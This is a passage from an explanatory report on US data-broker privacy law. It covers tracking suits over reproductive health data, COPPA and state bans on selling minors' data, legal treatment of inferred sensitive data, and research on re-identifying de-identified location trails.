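MediaPost's *Planned Parenthood Hit With Privacy Suit Over Analytics Tools* (2026) reports that four visitors to Planned Parenthood's website filed a proposed class action against the organisation in June 2026. They allege that the site sent visitors' sensitive health data to outside companies, including Google. This is another case about tracking tools on an organisation's own site, and the coverage does not describe a sale by a data broker.

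Planned Parenthood provides health care, so HIPAA applies to its patients' records. It is less clear that HIPAA protects someone who reads about abortion on its website but never becomes a patient. AB 45 would also do little for that reader, because its rule on data collected at family planning centres exempts health care providers, and she may have been reading at home.

A federal judge in California has refused to certify a class in a case about tracking technology on the Planned Parenthood Federation of America's website. Law360's *Class Cert. Denied In Planned Parenthood Tracking Tech Row* reports that the judge found the plaintiffs' attempt to offer classwide evidence amounted to "speculation and conjecture". This suit is probably earlier than the June one, because courts rarely decide class certification within a few months of a complaint. The June plaintiffs may still face a similar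 difficulty, because what a tracking tool collects can vary with the pages a person visits and her browser settings, so proof about one visitor may not hold for the rest.

A September 2026 suit over the pregnancy website BabyCenter is more closely connected to the data broker industry. *BabyCenter tracked users who opted out of cookies* (Richards, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege BabyCenter and its parent companies let Google, LiveRamp and dozens of advertisers collect data on users' browsing about pregnancy after those users had declined cookies. BabyCenter is a first party, but LiveRamp is the identity-resolution company from Konitzer and Rothschild's study. The claim is untested, but if it is true, a company whose business is linking records to people received data about who was reading about pregnancy.

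### Whether anyone has trained a model on this data

None of these cases documents anyone training a model on reproductive health data. The Veritas Society used Near's data to select an audience. The Flo verdict concerned the recording of users' answers, not what Meta may have done with them later. Advertising platforms use models to decide who sees which ad, and data from a period tracker could well have influenced one of those models, but that is an inference from how such platforms work.

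In 2012, Charles Duhigg reported in The New York Times Magazine that Target's statisticians had studied the purchases of women on its baby-shower registry. They found about 25 products that together predicted pregnancy, and used them to give other shoppers a pregnancy score. This was a standard propensity score, with labels taken from the registry. Because those labels came from Target's own customers, the case is not evidence of a broker supplying reproductive data for training.

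Brokers that sell inferences about pregnancy may have built similar models or may rely on handwritten rules such as "bought prenatal vitamins". California's registry does not distinguish between the two. The movement model SeMoFlow was trained on Veraset records that may have included visits to clinics. If they did, reproductive health data has already been used to train a generative model, though only incidentally.

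## Minors' data

A record about a child often looks just like a record about an adult, whereas coordinates are recognisable as location data and a record of a pregnancy test as health data. Laws on minors' data therefore have to specify an age limit and how much a seller must know about a person's age before the law applies.

### Three age limits

US privacy laws set the age limit for protecting minors' data at 13, 16 or 18. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13. Oregon bans the sale of data about people under 16, and California uses the same age limit when brokers register. Maryland and Connecticut protect people until they turn 18.

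The age limit for a "child" can differ between laws even within one state. Maryland's privacy act uses COPPA's definition, under 13, so a 15-year-old is not a child under that act, although it still forbids companies to sell her data. The Maryland Kids Code, a separate law on online services, defines a child as anyone under 18.

Whether a state's ban on selling minors' data covers people under 16 or under 18 matters for college recruitment. High-school students due to graduate in 2028 are usually 16 or 17 in December 2026. A broker selling a list of these students then would break Maryland's and Connecticut's bans, which cover people under 18, if it had the required knowledge of their ages. Most of the students would be too old for Oregon's ban, which covers people under 16.

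### What the seller must know

Most of these laws apply only if the company has some knowledge of a person's age. Under an "actual knowledge" standard, the law applies if the company knows that the person is a minor, for instance because the record includes a birth date. Wilful disregard means the company had good reason to suspect this and chose not to find out. A "should have known" standard is stricter, because a company can be liable for failing to notice what a careful company would have noticed. A few laws have no knowledge standard. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) gives Louisiana's HB 61, a law on minors' use of online services, as an example.

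A game company can ask players their age, but a data broker has no direct contact with the people in its data and receives only the fields its supplier sends. Kochava's location feed, for example, had no age field. A broker that wants to avoid actual knowledge that it holds children's data can ask its suppliers to leave out birth dates, or choose not to analyse its data for signs of age.

Other brokers sell birth dates and can work out from them who is a minor, so they would find it harder to claim ignorance. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026) lists name, address and date of birth among the first items in its definition of "brokered personal data".

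A birth year alone does not always show whether someone is under 16. Everyone born in 2010 turns 16 during 2026. If their birthdays are spread evenly over the year, about half of them were still under 16 on July 1, and about 7% were on December 5. A broker with only the year knows that its file contains some people under 16, but not which ones. Oregon's ban depends on what the seller knows about "a consumer", and its text does not address this case.

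Location data can also reveal age. A phone that spends every weekday from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. at a middle school and every night at the same house probably belongs to a pupil or a member of staff. A broker that has never looked for such patterns has no actual knowledge of the owner's age. It might be guilty of wilful disregard if an employee pointed out the pattern and managers decided not to investigate. Under a "should have known" standard, a regulator could argue that the broker already had the evidence in its own database.

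The main objection to a stricter standard is that companies would have to learn more about everyone to identify the children. The broker, for example, would have to study people's movements more closely to tell pupils from teachers. But it could instead stop selling records from phones that are regularly at schools during the day, without having to judge any owner's age.

Congress is considering changes to the federal standard. The Senate has approved a bill, COPPA 2.0, that would also cover knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). A House proposal would keep the actual knowledge standard for smaller companies. Larger platforms would also need parental consent if they wilfully disregarded information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that a user was a child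 or teenager.

In June, the House passed a wider package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Roll Call's source said the revised text would also create a data broker registry. A Senate panel advanced its own measure in August, but its differences with the House left the outcome uncertain, according to Kimery (2026, *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill*).

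### What COPPA covers

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a rule last amended in 2025. COPPA applies to operators of websites and online services directed to children under 13, and to operators that actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires operators to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing a child's information. Parents can review the information and have it deleted. An operator can't require a child to give more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity.

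An operator's obligations regarding age depend on its audience. A site aimed mainly at children must treat every visitor as a child. A site directed to children but with another main audience may ask visitors their age and apply the rule only to those who say they are under 13. It must ask neutrally, without filling in an adult age by default or encouraging children to lie. Some commenters wanted operators to check the answers, while another warned that age verification would mean collecting more personal data. The FTC said it lacked the evidence to weigh these proposals and did not require operators to check the answers.

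COPPA has a large gap because it covers only personal information collected online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission explains that an operator that learns a visitor's age from another source, such as a reliable outside platform, has not collected "personal information" under the rule. By the same logic, COPPA doesn't cover a child's birth date that her mother enters in an insurance form, a baby registry that parents fill in, or a list of pupils that a school supplies. It also doesn't cover a paper summer-camp form, even if the child fills it in, or anything a 13-year-old tells an app. A broker could therefore hold a seven-year-old's name, address and school without any duties under COPPA.

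The law is more likely to cover brokers that collect data through other companies' apps than brokers that buy the same data later and have no direct contact with the child. A company whose plug-in gathers information on a child-directed site can be liable as an operator if it actually knows that the information comes directly from that site's users.

### The 2025 amendments

The FTC published its amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule on April 22, 2025. They took effect that June, and operators had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. The agency had last amended the rule in 2013.

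The most important change for data brokers is that operators must now get separate verifiable parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties. Operators already had to let parents agree to the collection of that information without also agreeing to its disclosure. Separate consent is not required if the disclosure is "integral" to the service, which the FTC considers it to be if the operator must make it to provide what the customer asked for. Selling a child's information or disclosing it for advertising does not qualify.

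A parent can give both consents during the same sign-up, but must approve the disclosure with a separate action. An operator may also wait to ask for consent to disclosure until the child tries to use a feature that involves sharing data. It must then tell the parent what information it will disclose, which companies or types of company will receive it, and why. The child can still use the service if the parent refuses the disclosure.

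Several commenters expected a requirement for separate parental consent to reduce the flow of children's information to data brokers. Others warned that parents would tire of consent requests. A coalition of children's advocates described how marketers match their own data with an operator's through "data clean rooms", systems that let companies compare records under restrictions. The Federal Trade Commission replied that an operator needs separate consent to release a child's information for a purpose that isn't integral to its service, whether or not it uses a clean room.

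The agency applied the same reasoning to AI. It wrote that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral to the service and require separate consent. Suppose a homework app for ten-year-olds sends a pupil's question to an outside company, whose language model writes the answer. This disclosure is integral because the app needs it to provide the answer. If the app also sends the question so that the company can train its next model, it needs separate consent from the parent.

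This statement appears in the FTC's explanation of the amendments. The amended consent provision uses the general word "integral" and does not mention AI. The statement also concerns disclosure to third parties, so it would not require separate consent if the homework app trained its own model. The app would still need the parent's consent to collect and use the information, and would have to disclose its purpose for keeping it. The rule defines disclosure as a release "in identifiable form", which may allow an operator to share data after removing names and identifiers.

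Some commenters asked the FTC to say that AI training is never integral to a website or online service. They were worried about the practice, but their request isn't evidence that operators had sold children's data to AI developers.

The amendments also prohibit operators from keeping children's information indefinitely or for longer than is reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which they collected it. Each operator must publish a written policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it.

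Game companies and others asked for exceptions, for example to preserve a child's scores and purchases or to honour a lifetime subscription. The FTC refused, but said an operator may keep information for a set period after a child stops using the service if it has a business need and explains this in its policy. The agency also dropped a proposed ban on keeping information for a "secondary purpose", because the phrase confused commenters. An operator can therefore list improving its service as one of several purposes. The rule sets no specific time limit for that purpose, so an operator that trains models has some room to choose how long it keeps the data.

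An operator that discloses children's information must get written assurances that the recipient will keep it secure and confidential, though an email can be enough. The FTC had proposed rules for educational technology but did not adopt them because the Department of Education was planning changes to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records.

### State limits on selling minors' data

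State laws can apply to a broker that COPPA doesn't cover, because many of them restrict the sale of minors' data. They differ in the ages they cover, the knowledge they require and whether anyone can consent to the sale.

| Law | Ages covered | What the company must know | Can consent permit a sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (federal) | Under 13 | Nothing about the individual if the service is directed mainly to children; otherwise actual knowledge | Yes, a parent's separate consent |
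| California | Under 16 | Actual knowledge, including wilful disregard | Yes, from the teenager, or from a parent if the child is under 13 |
| Oregon | Under 16 | Actual knowledge or wilful disregard | No |
| Connecticut | 13 to 17 | Actual knowledge or wilful disregard | No |
| Maryland | Under 18 | Knew or should have known | No |

Section 1798.120 of California's Civil Code sets an opt-in rule for selling minors' personal data. The state otherwise mostly lets businesses sell personal data until people object.

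Oregon used to have a similar rule for teenagers. According to the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *HB 2008 B Staff Measure Summary*, a company needed consent to sell the data of a person it knew to be 13, 14 or 15. Since January 2026, such sales have been illegal even with consent. The legislature also barred companies from using data about people under 16 for targeted advertising, or for profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A broker's customer may therefore be unable to use a list of 15-year-olds to target ads, even if it obtained the list lawfully.

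Maryland's standard is the strictest of the five. The statute, as published by CounselStack, bans selling a person's data if the seller "knew or should have known" that the person was under 18. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims writes that this may require more diligence than the standards in California and Florida. Maryland also bans all sales of sensitive data, which includes personal data about anyone the company "knows or has reason to know" is under 13.

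The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* does not cover some small sellers. It generally covers a company that handled the data of at least 35,000 state residents in the previous year, or at least 10,000 if it also made more than 20% of its revenue from selling personal data. A firm that sold a list of 9,000 Maryland students and held no other data on the state's residents would fall below both thresholds. The act also exempts personal data that FERPA regulates, though this exemption may not apply once a school has released the data to a broker.

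Connecticut's rules cover companies of any size that offer personal data for sale, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2025). Before July 2026, a company could sell the data of 13- to 15-year-olds with their consent. The state then banned these sales even with consent and extended the ban to 16- and 17-year-olds. Companies that offer online services to minors face further limits, including a rule that they may collect a minor's precise geolocation only if it is strictly necessary to provide the service.

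Connecticut's general ban on selling minors' data starts at age 13. The state treats data collected from a known child under 13 as sensitive, and the 2025 amendments allow the sale of sensitive data with consent. Companies that offer online services to minors cannot sell such data at all, but most brokers offer no such service. Read literally, the law might let a broker sell a ten-year-old's data with a parent's consent, even though the broker could not sell a 15-year-old's data with anyone's consent. In practice, a broker that has never dealt with the family is unlikely to have a parent's consent.

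A new teen privacy law in Arkansas took effect around the same time as Connecticut's changes (Swift, 2026, *Connecticut links minors' privacy, addictive design bans*). New Jersey's privacy act treats data collected from a known child as sensitive, so the state's new ban on selling sensitive data probably covers it.

### Where brokers get data on minors

About 20 brokers in California's 2025 registry declared that they collect minors' data, but they did not have to say where they got it. EPIC's *Updated COPPA Rule (Finally) Finalized Today* (2025) asserts that apps and websites routinely sell children's personal information to data brokers and others. Enforcement cases give more detail about particular companies, but most of these cases involve the businesses that first collected the data.

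In September 2025, the FTC announced a case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable toy robots. Its Android app required users to turn on location sharing. According to the complaint, the app contained another company's software kit, which collected children's precise locations without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. The case shows how a child's location can reach a company the family has never heard of, but it does not show that anyone resold the data.

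Two months later, California's attorney general announced a $1.4 million settlement with the mobile game company Jam City. The state alleged, among other things, that some of its games had sold or shared the data of players aged 13 to 15 without their opt-in consent. COPPA would not have protected these players because they were too old.

Colleges pay for the names of students who might apply, and test companies are well placed to supply them. In 2024, the College Board, which runs the SAT, agreed to pay New York $750,000 over data from students who took its exams at school. It had asked students for information such as their grades, intended subjects and parents' education, and had licensed it to colleges and scholarship programmes. The state said that the College Board had improperly shared data on more than 237,000 New York students in 2019. Because the College Board collected this data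 directly from students, it was a first party and not a data broker.

Under FERPA, schools can also disclose "directory information", such as a pupil's name, address and year group, without a parent's consent, as long as they have told parents about the practice and given them a chance to refuse. A company that obtains such a directory can combine it with other records. Datamasters' spreadsheet of California students shows that resellers also offer student data, but the order against the company does not name the original source.

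Household records are a third source of data about minors. Parents reveal facts about their children when they register a pram, join a retailer's baby club or apply for family insurance. A broker can add these facts to the parent's record without creating one for the child. Datamasters' childhood asthma list may have come from such records. If it named only parents, the company might not have regarded it as minors' data.

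State enforcers have so far paid close attention to online services. JD Supra's *Connecticut Signals Heightened Enforcement of Minors’ Data Privacy* describes an investigation by Connecticut's attorney general into a chatbot company whose design features allegedly harmed minors. The case concerns how the product's design affects young users and does not test the state's ban on selling their data.

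### Parents, shared tablets and former children

Gravy Analytics' segment "Parents with Young Kids" consisted of phones that it attributed to adults. The state bans on selling minors' data depend on the age of the person whose data the company sells. Here that person is the parent, so the bans would probably not apply, although the label reveals that a child lives in the household. They might apply to a more detailed record, such as "Two children, aged 4 and 7" at a particular address, because it describes two identifiable people, and a broker that sells their ages can hardly claim not to know them. COPPA still wouldn't apply if the information came from the parents.

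The label can also be wrong. If a broker builds the segment from phones detected at playgrounds, the segment may include a 12-year-old who carries her own phone. The broker's record would then label a child as a parent, and the broker could cite that record as evidence that it believed she was an adult. A Maryland regulator could reply that anyone who sells data about playground visits should expect it to include children.

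A father may read the news on a shared tablet in the morning, and his eight-year-old may play a colouring game on it in the afternoon. A broker receives both records under one advertising ID. If the colouring game is aimed mainly at children, COPPA requires its maker to treat every player as a child, even when the father is playing. The news app's maker has no reason to think a child uses the tablet, but a broker whose records include app names can see that the same device runs both apps. Standard bid requests in ad auctions also have a field that marks a request as subject to COPPA, so a broker that collects auction data may receive explicit notice that the law applies.

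None of the state bans explains how to treat a device with two users, such as a tablet shared by a father and his child. The broker could remove the records that came from children's apps and sell the rest, but the child may also have used the father's video app. Removing all of the tablet's records would be safer, though the broker would lose some data about the father. A broker that deleted the app names and kept selling everything would risk a finding of wilful disregard, at least if it did so to avoid learning who was a child.

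Legal protection for minors' data may also end as they grow up. Maryland forbids a sale if the company knew or should have known that the consumer "is under the age of 18", and Oregon's ban likewise refers to a consumer who "is" under 16. The present tense suggests that both bans depend on the person's age on the day of the sale. If so, a broker in Oregon could keep a record of what a girl did at 12 and sell it on her 16th birthday, unless another rule, such as the ban on selling precise geolocation, still protected it.

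Unlike the state bans, which lapse when a child reaches a certain age, COPPA's retention limit still applies after a child turns 13 to information that an operator collected from her earlier. A game company therefore cannot keep a ten-year-old's details indefinitely and wait for her to become an adult. But COPPA sets no deletion date for a broker that got the same details from her parents' purchases, so the broker can keep them until the state bans no longer cover her.

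## Inferred and de-identified data

Brokers often sell inferences about people, or records without names. An inference that a woman is pregnant gets the stronger protection for sensitive data only if the law treats inferences like recorded facts. Records without names may get no protection, since most state privacy laws exempt de-identified data.

### When a guess counts as sensitive data

Many privacy laws protect data "revealing" a trait such as religion or a health condition. This wording leaves it unclear whether a company that estimates a trait has revealed it. Other laws cover inferences explicitly. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010*, for example, defines consumer health data to include "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data by any means, including algorithms or machine learning".

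Under *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-2.02*, the word "revealing" in Colorado's statute includes inferences that a company makes from personal data and that are "used to indicate" a person's race, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. The 2024 text gives the example of a company that uses precise location data to infer that someone visited a reproductive health clinic, and then infers a health condition from the visit. The Colorado Department of Law's *Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) appear to drop that example but keep inferences within "revealing".

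Colorado allows a company to make some sensitive inferences without consent if it deletes them within 24 hours, does not sell or share them, and uses them only for the purpose it disclosed (*4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-6.10*). A data broker therefore cannot rely on this exception for inferences it sells.

The California Legislature's stalled *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) reprints the state's definition of sensitive data from section 1798.140 of the Civil Code. The definition covers data that "reveals" certain facts, including precise geolocation, and data "collected and analyzed concerning a consumer's health". It does not mention inferences about health. But it excludes inferred information from neural data (measurements of nervous system activity), and the lack of a similar exclusion for health suggests that a pregnancy score counts as sensitive data.

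| Law | Key wording | Does it name inferences? | Does it cover a false guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, sensitive data | "reveals"; "concerning a consumer's health" | No, though the definition of personal information does | Probably, for health |
| California, broker registration | "Inferences about the consumer" | Yes | Probably |
| Colorado | "revealing", including inferences "used to indicate" a trait | Yes, by regulation | Probably |
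| Washington, health data | "associate or identify" | Yes | Probably |

These definitions apply most clearly to the company that makes the inference. Suppose a broker sells shopping histories that contain no health labels, and the buyer uses them to train a model that predicts pregnancy. Under Colorado's regulation, the buyer makes a sensitive inference when it uses the model to score people. The broker has made no inference, so it can argue that it sold ordinary data.

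A broader reading of "revealing" would cover any data from which someone could work out a sensitive trait. This reading would close the gap, and it fits how brokers' customers use data. But a good enough model can infer a sensitive trait from almost any detailed record, so companies might need consent to handle grocery receipts. Colorado's phrase "used to indicate" avoids that result but does not cover the seller of the raw data.

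### California's official position on inferences

California's right to know lets people see the personal information a business holds about them. In response to a state legislator's question, Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* that this right covers inferences the business generated itself, unless a statutory exception applies (Bonta and Lee, 2022).

Under their test, the business must have drawn the inference from a type of information listed in the statute's definition of personal information, and it must use the inference to build a profile of the consumer. The list is so long that almost any inference meets the first condition. A shop that works out a customer's nine-digit ZIP code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it does not meet the second, but a shop that labels her "likely pregnant" to choose her coupons would meet both.

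One argument for withholding inferences was that the statute covers information a business has "collected", and a business generates inferences rather than collecting them. Bonta and Lee replied that the statute entitles people to the information collected "about" them, not only what the business collected from them. Inferences are covered whether the business bought the underlying facts from a broker or found them in public records. People can therefore request an inference drawn from property records, even though they can't request the records themselves.

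Businesses had also warned that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Bonta and Lee answered that a business must disclose what it inferred about the individual, but not the algorithm it used. A woman could therefore learn that a retailer had labelled her as pregnant without learning how much weight its model gave to unscented lotion. A business that claims the label is a trade secret must prove that it is.

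The opinion does not bind courts. It concerns access to personal information in general and does not decide whether inferences about health get the extra protections for sensitive data. But its reasoning supports the view that they do, because it treats an inference as information the business has collected about the person.

### False guesses and low probabilities

A law on data that reveals someone's health would be very hard to apply if it covered only accurate labels. A broker that wrongly labelled a woman as pregnant might argue for that reading, because in ordinary English nobody can reveal something untrue. But on the pregnancy list in the earlier worked example, 77% of the people were not pregnant, and the seller could not tell which. It would have to find out who was pregnant before it knew which rows the law protected.

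California's definition of an inference includes "assumptions" as well as conclusions, and does not require them to be correct. Bonta and Lee noted that wrong or outdated inferences about pregnancy or addiction can be especially painful. California lets people ask a business to correct inaccurate information, but a woman who disputes a pregnancy label may have to give the company accurate information about her health.

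A score is also only a probability. California requires a "probabilistic identifier" to identify a person or device with a certainty of "more probable than not", but it sets no threshold for inferences. A 17% chance that a woman is pregnant could therefore count as an inference about her, while a 15% chance that a record belongs to her would be too low for a probabilistic identifier. Konitzer and Rothschild's estimates for correct links at Kochava and LiveRamp were about that low. Missing the threshold would help the brokers little, because an advertising ID counts as a unique identifier by itself.

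### Guesses about age

Colorado's list of sensitive inferences does not include age. Laws on minors' data instead depend largely on what a company knows about a person's age, so its guess that someone is a child matters as evidence of that knowledge.

Colorado's draft rules gave the example of a company that estimates from a person's posts, or from data it got elsewhere, that he is a minor, and then serves him ads on that basis. The attorney general may treat this as a sign of wilful disregard. The final rules kept this factor, according to McDermott's *CPA changes address consent for minors’ use of addictive features*. No single factor is decisive, and the Colorado Department of Law did not propose requiring companies to verify ages or collect extra data to estimate them.

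The draft does not give a probability at which an estimate becomes knowledge. If a model estimates a 60% chance that a user is a minor and the company sends him ads for teenagers, the company has acted on that estimate and would struggle to disclaim it. An unused score of 60% is weaker evidence of knowledge. Because an estimate can count as knowledge, companies have a reason to avoid estimating age at all, as they do under an actual knowledge standard.

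### Turning a location into a label

Data inferred from location can also fall outside an order about location. In 2024, the FTC prohibited the location broker X-Mode Social from selling or using data about visits to sensitive locations. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* quotes the order's exception for converting the data into something that "is not Location Data". Read literally, that exception could cover a label such as "interested in fertility treatment" that X-Mode derived from clinic visits.

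The 2026 Kochava order restricts the sale and disclosure of data but does not ban its use. Two former FTC officials and a former Consumer Financial Protection Bureau official warn in the Yale Journal on Regulation that a broker can sort people into sensitive segments and use the labels to influence the ads or prices those people see, without necessarily selling the underlying data.

### The legal test for de-identified data

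The usual state test for de-identified data closely follows one that the FTC set out in 2012. Under the FTC's test, as quoted by JD Supra, data falls outside the agency's privacy framework if a company takes reasonable measures to de-identify it, publicly commits not to re-identify it, and contractually prohibits recipients from trying to re-identify it. The measures must give the company "a reasonable level of justified confidence" that nobody can reasonably link the data to a particular person or device, or use it to infer information about them.

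California and Washington put similar conditions in their statutes. Both require that the data cannot reasonably be used to "infer information about" a particular consumer or otherwise be linked to one. Washington's definition also covers a device linked to the consumer. The public commitment and the contract are promises that any broker can make, but whether the data meets the rest of the test is a question of fact.

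A location feed with the names deleted is still personal data if it contains advertising IDs, because both states treat a device identifier as a way to recognise a person. A broker could replace each advertising ID with a random number and keep a table linking the two. California calls this pseudonymisation and defines it separately from de-identification, because someone with the table can still attribute the records to a person.

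If the broker destroys the table, the random number still links one phone's location records into a trail. The legal question is then whether the trail can identify the phone's owner. California also generally forbids anyone to re-identify de-identified patient information, including by a statistical method or software, according to IRMI's *Further Amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*.

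### How many points single out a trail

The best-known test of whether a location trail is unique to one person is *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues. They studied the phone records of 1.5 million people, with each location recorded to the nearest hour and mobile antenna. Four points in time and place, picked at random from a person's trail, were enough to single out 95% of the people in the dataset.

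Researchers call this measure unicity. For *p* points, they pick *p* points from one person's trail and count how many trails in the dataset contain all of them. The person is unique if the answer is one. Unicity is the share of people who are unique:

*U*ₚ = (number of people singled out by *p* points) / *N*

where *N* is the number of people in the dataset.

De Montjoye and colleagues found that blurring the data reduced uniqueness only slowly, roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution. Making the data ten times coarser would therefore reduce uniqueness by only about 21% (10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79).

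A larger location dataset gives people some protection against re-identification, but the gain can be small. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), co-written by de Montjoye, tested the effect of size using three months of records from one million people. The researchers drew samples of increasing size and measured unicity, the share of people who can be singled out by a given number of location points. With three points, unicity fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. With two points, it was still 69% among a million.

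*Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a 2015 study of Shenzhen, China, found a lower figure. Four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and further points raised the share only to about 80%. Calling habits affect this share because call records log a phone's position when its owner uses it, so someone who rarely calls leaves little to match. Only 37% of Shenzhen's mobile users were frequent callers, compared with 80% in the United States. Infrequent calling gives less protection in brokers' feeds, since an app can log a phone's location when nobody is making a call.

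All these experiments take the attacker's known points from the dataset itself, so the attacker is never wrong about where or when. A real attacker may misremember a time, or the phone may have been off. Machine learning can reduce the need for exact matches by learning a person's habits. In *Interaction Data Are Identifiable Even Across Long Periods of Time* (2022), Creţu, Monti and colleagues trained a neural network on the phone records of more than 40,000 people. It learned a profile of each person from their contacts and their contacts' contacts, then searched for the same person in later records. It identified 52% of people correctly, and 24% after 20 weeks. The network used patterns of contact rather than places, so these percentages do not apply directly to location trails.

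### A worked example

Suppose that a dataset covers a city of one million people, and someone knows four coarse facts about one of them. Each fact places her in a certain district during a certain hour, and 2% of the population was there too. If the facts are independent, each one cuts the number of other people who match to a fiftieth. After *k* facts, the expected number is

1,000,000 × 0.02ᵏ.

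With four facts, the expected number of other people who match is 0.16. The chance that nobody else matches is then about e^(−0.16), or 85%, so she is probably the only candidate.

Independence means that knowing one of a person's locations does not help predict the next. Locations in real trails are not independent, because people have routines. Someone who was at home on Monday night is likely to be there on Tuesday night, so the second location adds little information. In the right-hand column below, 90% of the people seen in a district return at the same time the next day, and 5% of the residents who remain on the list work in the district where she works.

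| Known fact | Other people who match, if independent | Other people who match, with routines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| In her home district on Monday night | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| In her home district on Tuesday night | 400 | 18,000 |
| In her work district on Wednesday morning | 8 | 900 |
| In her work district on Thursday morning | 0.16 | 810 |

With routines, four facts leave 810 other candidates. The simple formula can also overestimate how many candidates remain. Few people who live in a northern suburb are in a southern one at 3 a.m., so one unusual trip may eliminate nearly everyone. Real experiments capture both effects and often use location points more precise than a district, which helps explain why they still single out most people.

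### Unique is not the same as named

A trail is unique if it is the only one in a dataset that fits certain facts, but that doesn't reveal its owner's name. De Montjoye and colleagues did not match their trails to names, although later writers have sometimes described the result as if they had. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, for example, reports that mobility data can "de-identify users with an accuracy of 95%".

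Someone needs outside information to identify the person behind a location trail. A man who knows where a colleague was on four occasions can find her trail and then see her other recorded movements, including any visit to a clinic. He must also know that she is in the dataset, because if it covers only some of the city's phones, hers might be missing and the one matching trail might belong to a stranger.

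A home address, like the one FTC staff found using Kochava's sample, is the most useful outside fact because property records link it to a name. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* also reports a finding by Zang and colleagues that the two most visited phone towers could identify up to 35% of users if home and work addresses were available. This is far below 95%, but it requires only two facts, which many employers already have.

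Researchers have also re-identified people in data that its publishers thought safe. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how they matched Netflix users' film ratings to reviews on the website IMDb. They also recovered poorly anonymized taxi IDs from New York, and paparazzi photographs showing those IDs made it possible to follow celebrities' trips. In public transport data from Riga, Latvia, they easily recovered the ticket IDs.

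Someone can learn a sensitive fact about a person without finding a unique location trail. If five trails fit what a man knows about his neighbour and all five include a visit to an abortion clinic, he learns that she went to one, even though he can't tell which trail is hers. The words "infer information about" in the legal test seem to cover this case, so a broker cannot pass just by showing that no trail is unique.

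### Aggregation, noise and differential privacy

Aggregation replaces individual location trails with totals, such as the number of phones that passed a shop each day. California exempts aggregate information, but its definition excludes collections of de-identified individual records.

Totals can still expose people when the groups are small or overlap. If one table shows that 12 residents of a street visited a clinic, and another that leaves out a single house shows 11, readers can work out that one person from that house visited. A publisher can suppress small totals, but must also check whether readers can reconstruct them by subtraction.

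Adding random noise makes subtraction unreliable. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about one person. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be the process that produces the output. The process is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

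A smaller ε gives stronger protection because the output depends less on whether any one person's data is included. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so an observer who put the odds that a woman visited a clinic at 1 to 99 could raise them to at most 1.65 to 99 after seeing the output, a probability of about 1.6%. This limit holds even if the observer knows everyone else's data.

How much accuracy is lost depends on what the buyer wants. For a single count, one person changes the total by at most 1, and a standard method at ε = 0.5 adds noise with a typical size of about 2.8. This hardly affects a count of 10,000 shoppers but may make a count of four patients useless. If each person can add 1 to each of 100 counts, the same method needs 100 times as much noise in every count, about 283. Protecting location trails therefore takes a lot of noise, because each person contributes many points.

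EPIC argues that nobody can meaningfully anonymise precise location data about individual devices and keep it useful. The unicity experiments support this for detailed trails, although a buyer who needs only rough patterns may accept heavily altered trails. The argument doesn't apply to totals across many devices, which can stay useful under strong privacy protection.

### "De-identified" data sold for training

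Daily totals are of little use for training a movement model such as SeMoFlow, which needs individual trails. Those trails are also the hardest data to de-identify. A broker that replaced advertising IDs with random numbers and sold months of precise trails would have a weak claim to the exemption for de-identified data. If the claim succeeded, most state privacy rules, including bans on selling precise geolocation, would not apply to the sale.

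The developer could ask for safer data, such as short fragments of trails that nobody can join together, or for a model that the broker has trained with differential privacy. This method limits how much each person's data can change the model and adds noise, which reduces the risk that the model memorises a record. It usually also makes the model less accurate, particularly about rare behaviour.

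Health records without coordinates can fail the test too. A row with no name might still contain a woman's birth date, ZIP code and the week she bought a pregnancy test. Her sister may know enough of these details to find the row and read the rest. Removing the birth date and replacing the ZIP code with a larger region would help, but how much the broker must remove or generalize depends on what else the row contains and what other data a buyer could match it to.

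The test also affects deletion requests. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules allow a broker to "delete" personal information by de-identifying or aggregating it. A broker that wrongly believed its location trails were de-identified could keep them and sell them for training after telling the state that it had deleted a person's record.

Even perfect de-identification protects only the people in the training data. A developer could train a pregnancy model with differential privacy on untraceable records, then apply it to a named customer's purchases. The model would still predict whether she was pregnant, because it learned a pattern that holds for women generally. That prediction is new personal information about her, and the law on inferences applies to it however the developer obtained the training data.

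## Which rules reach sale, use and training

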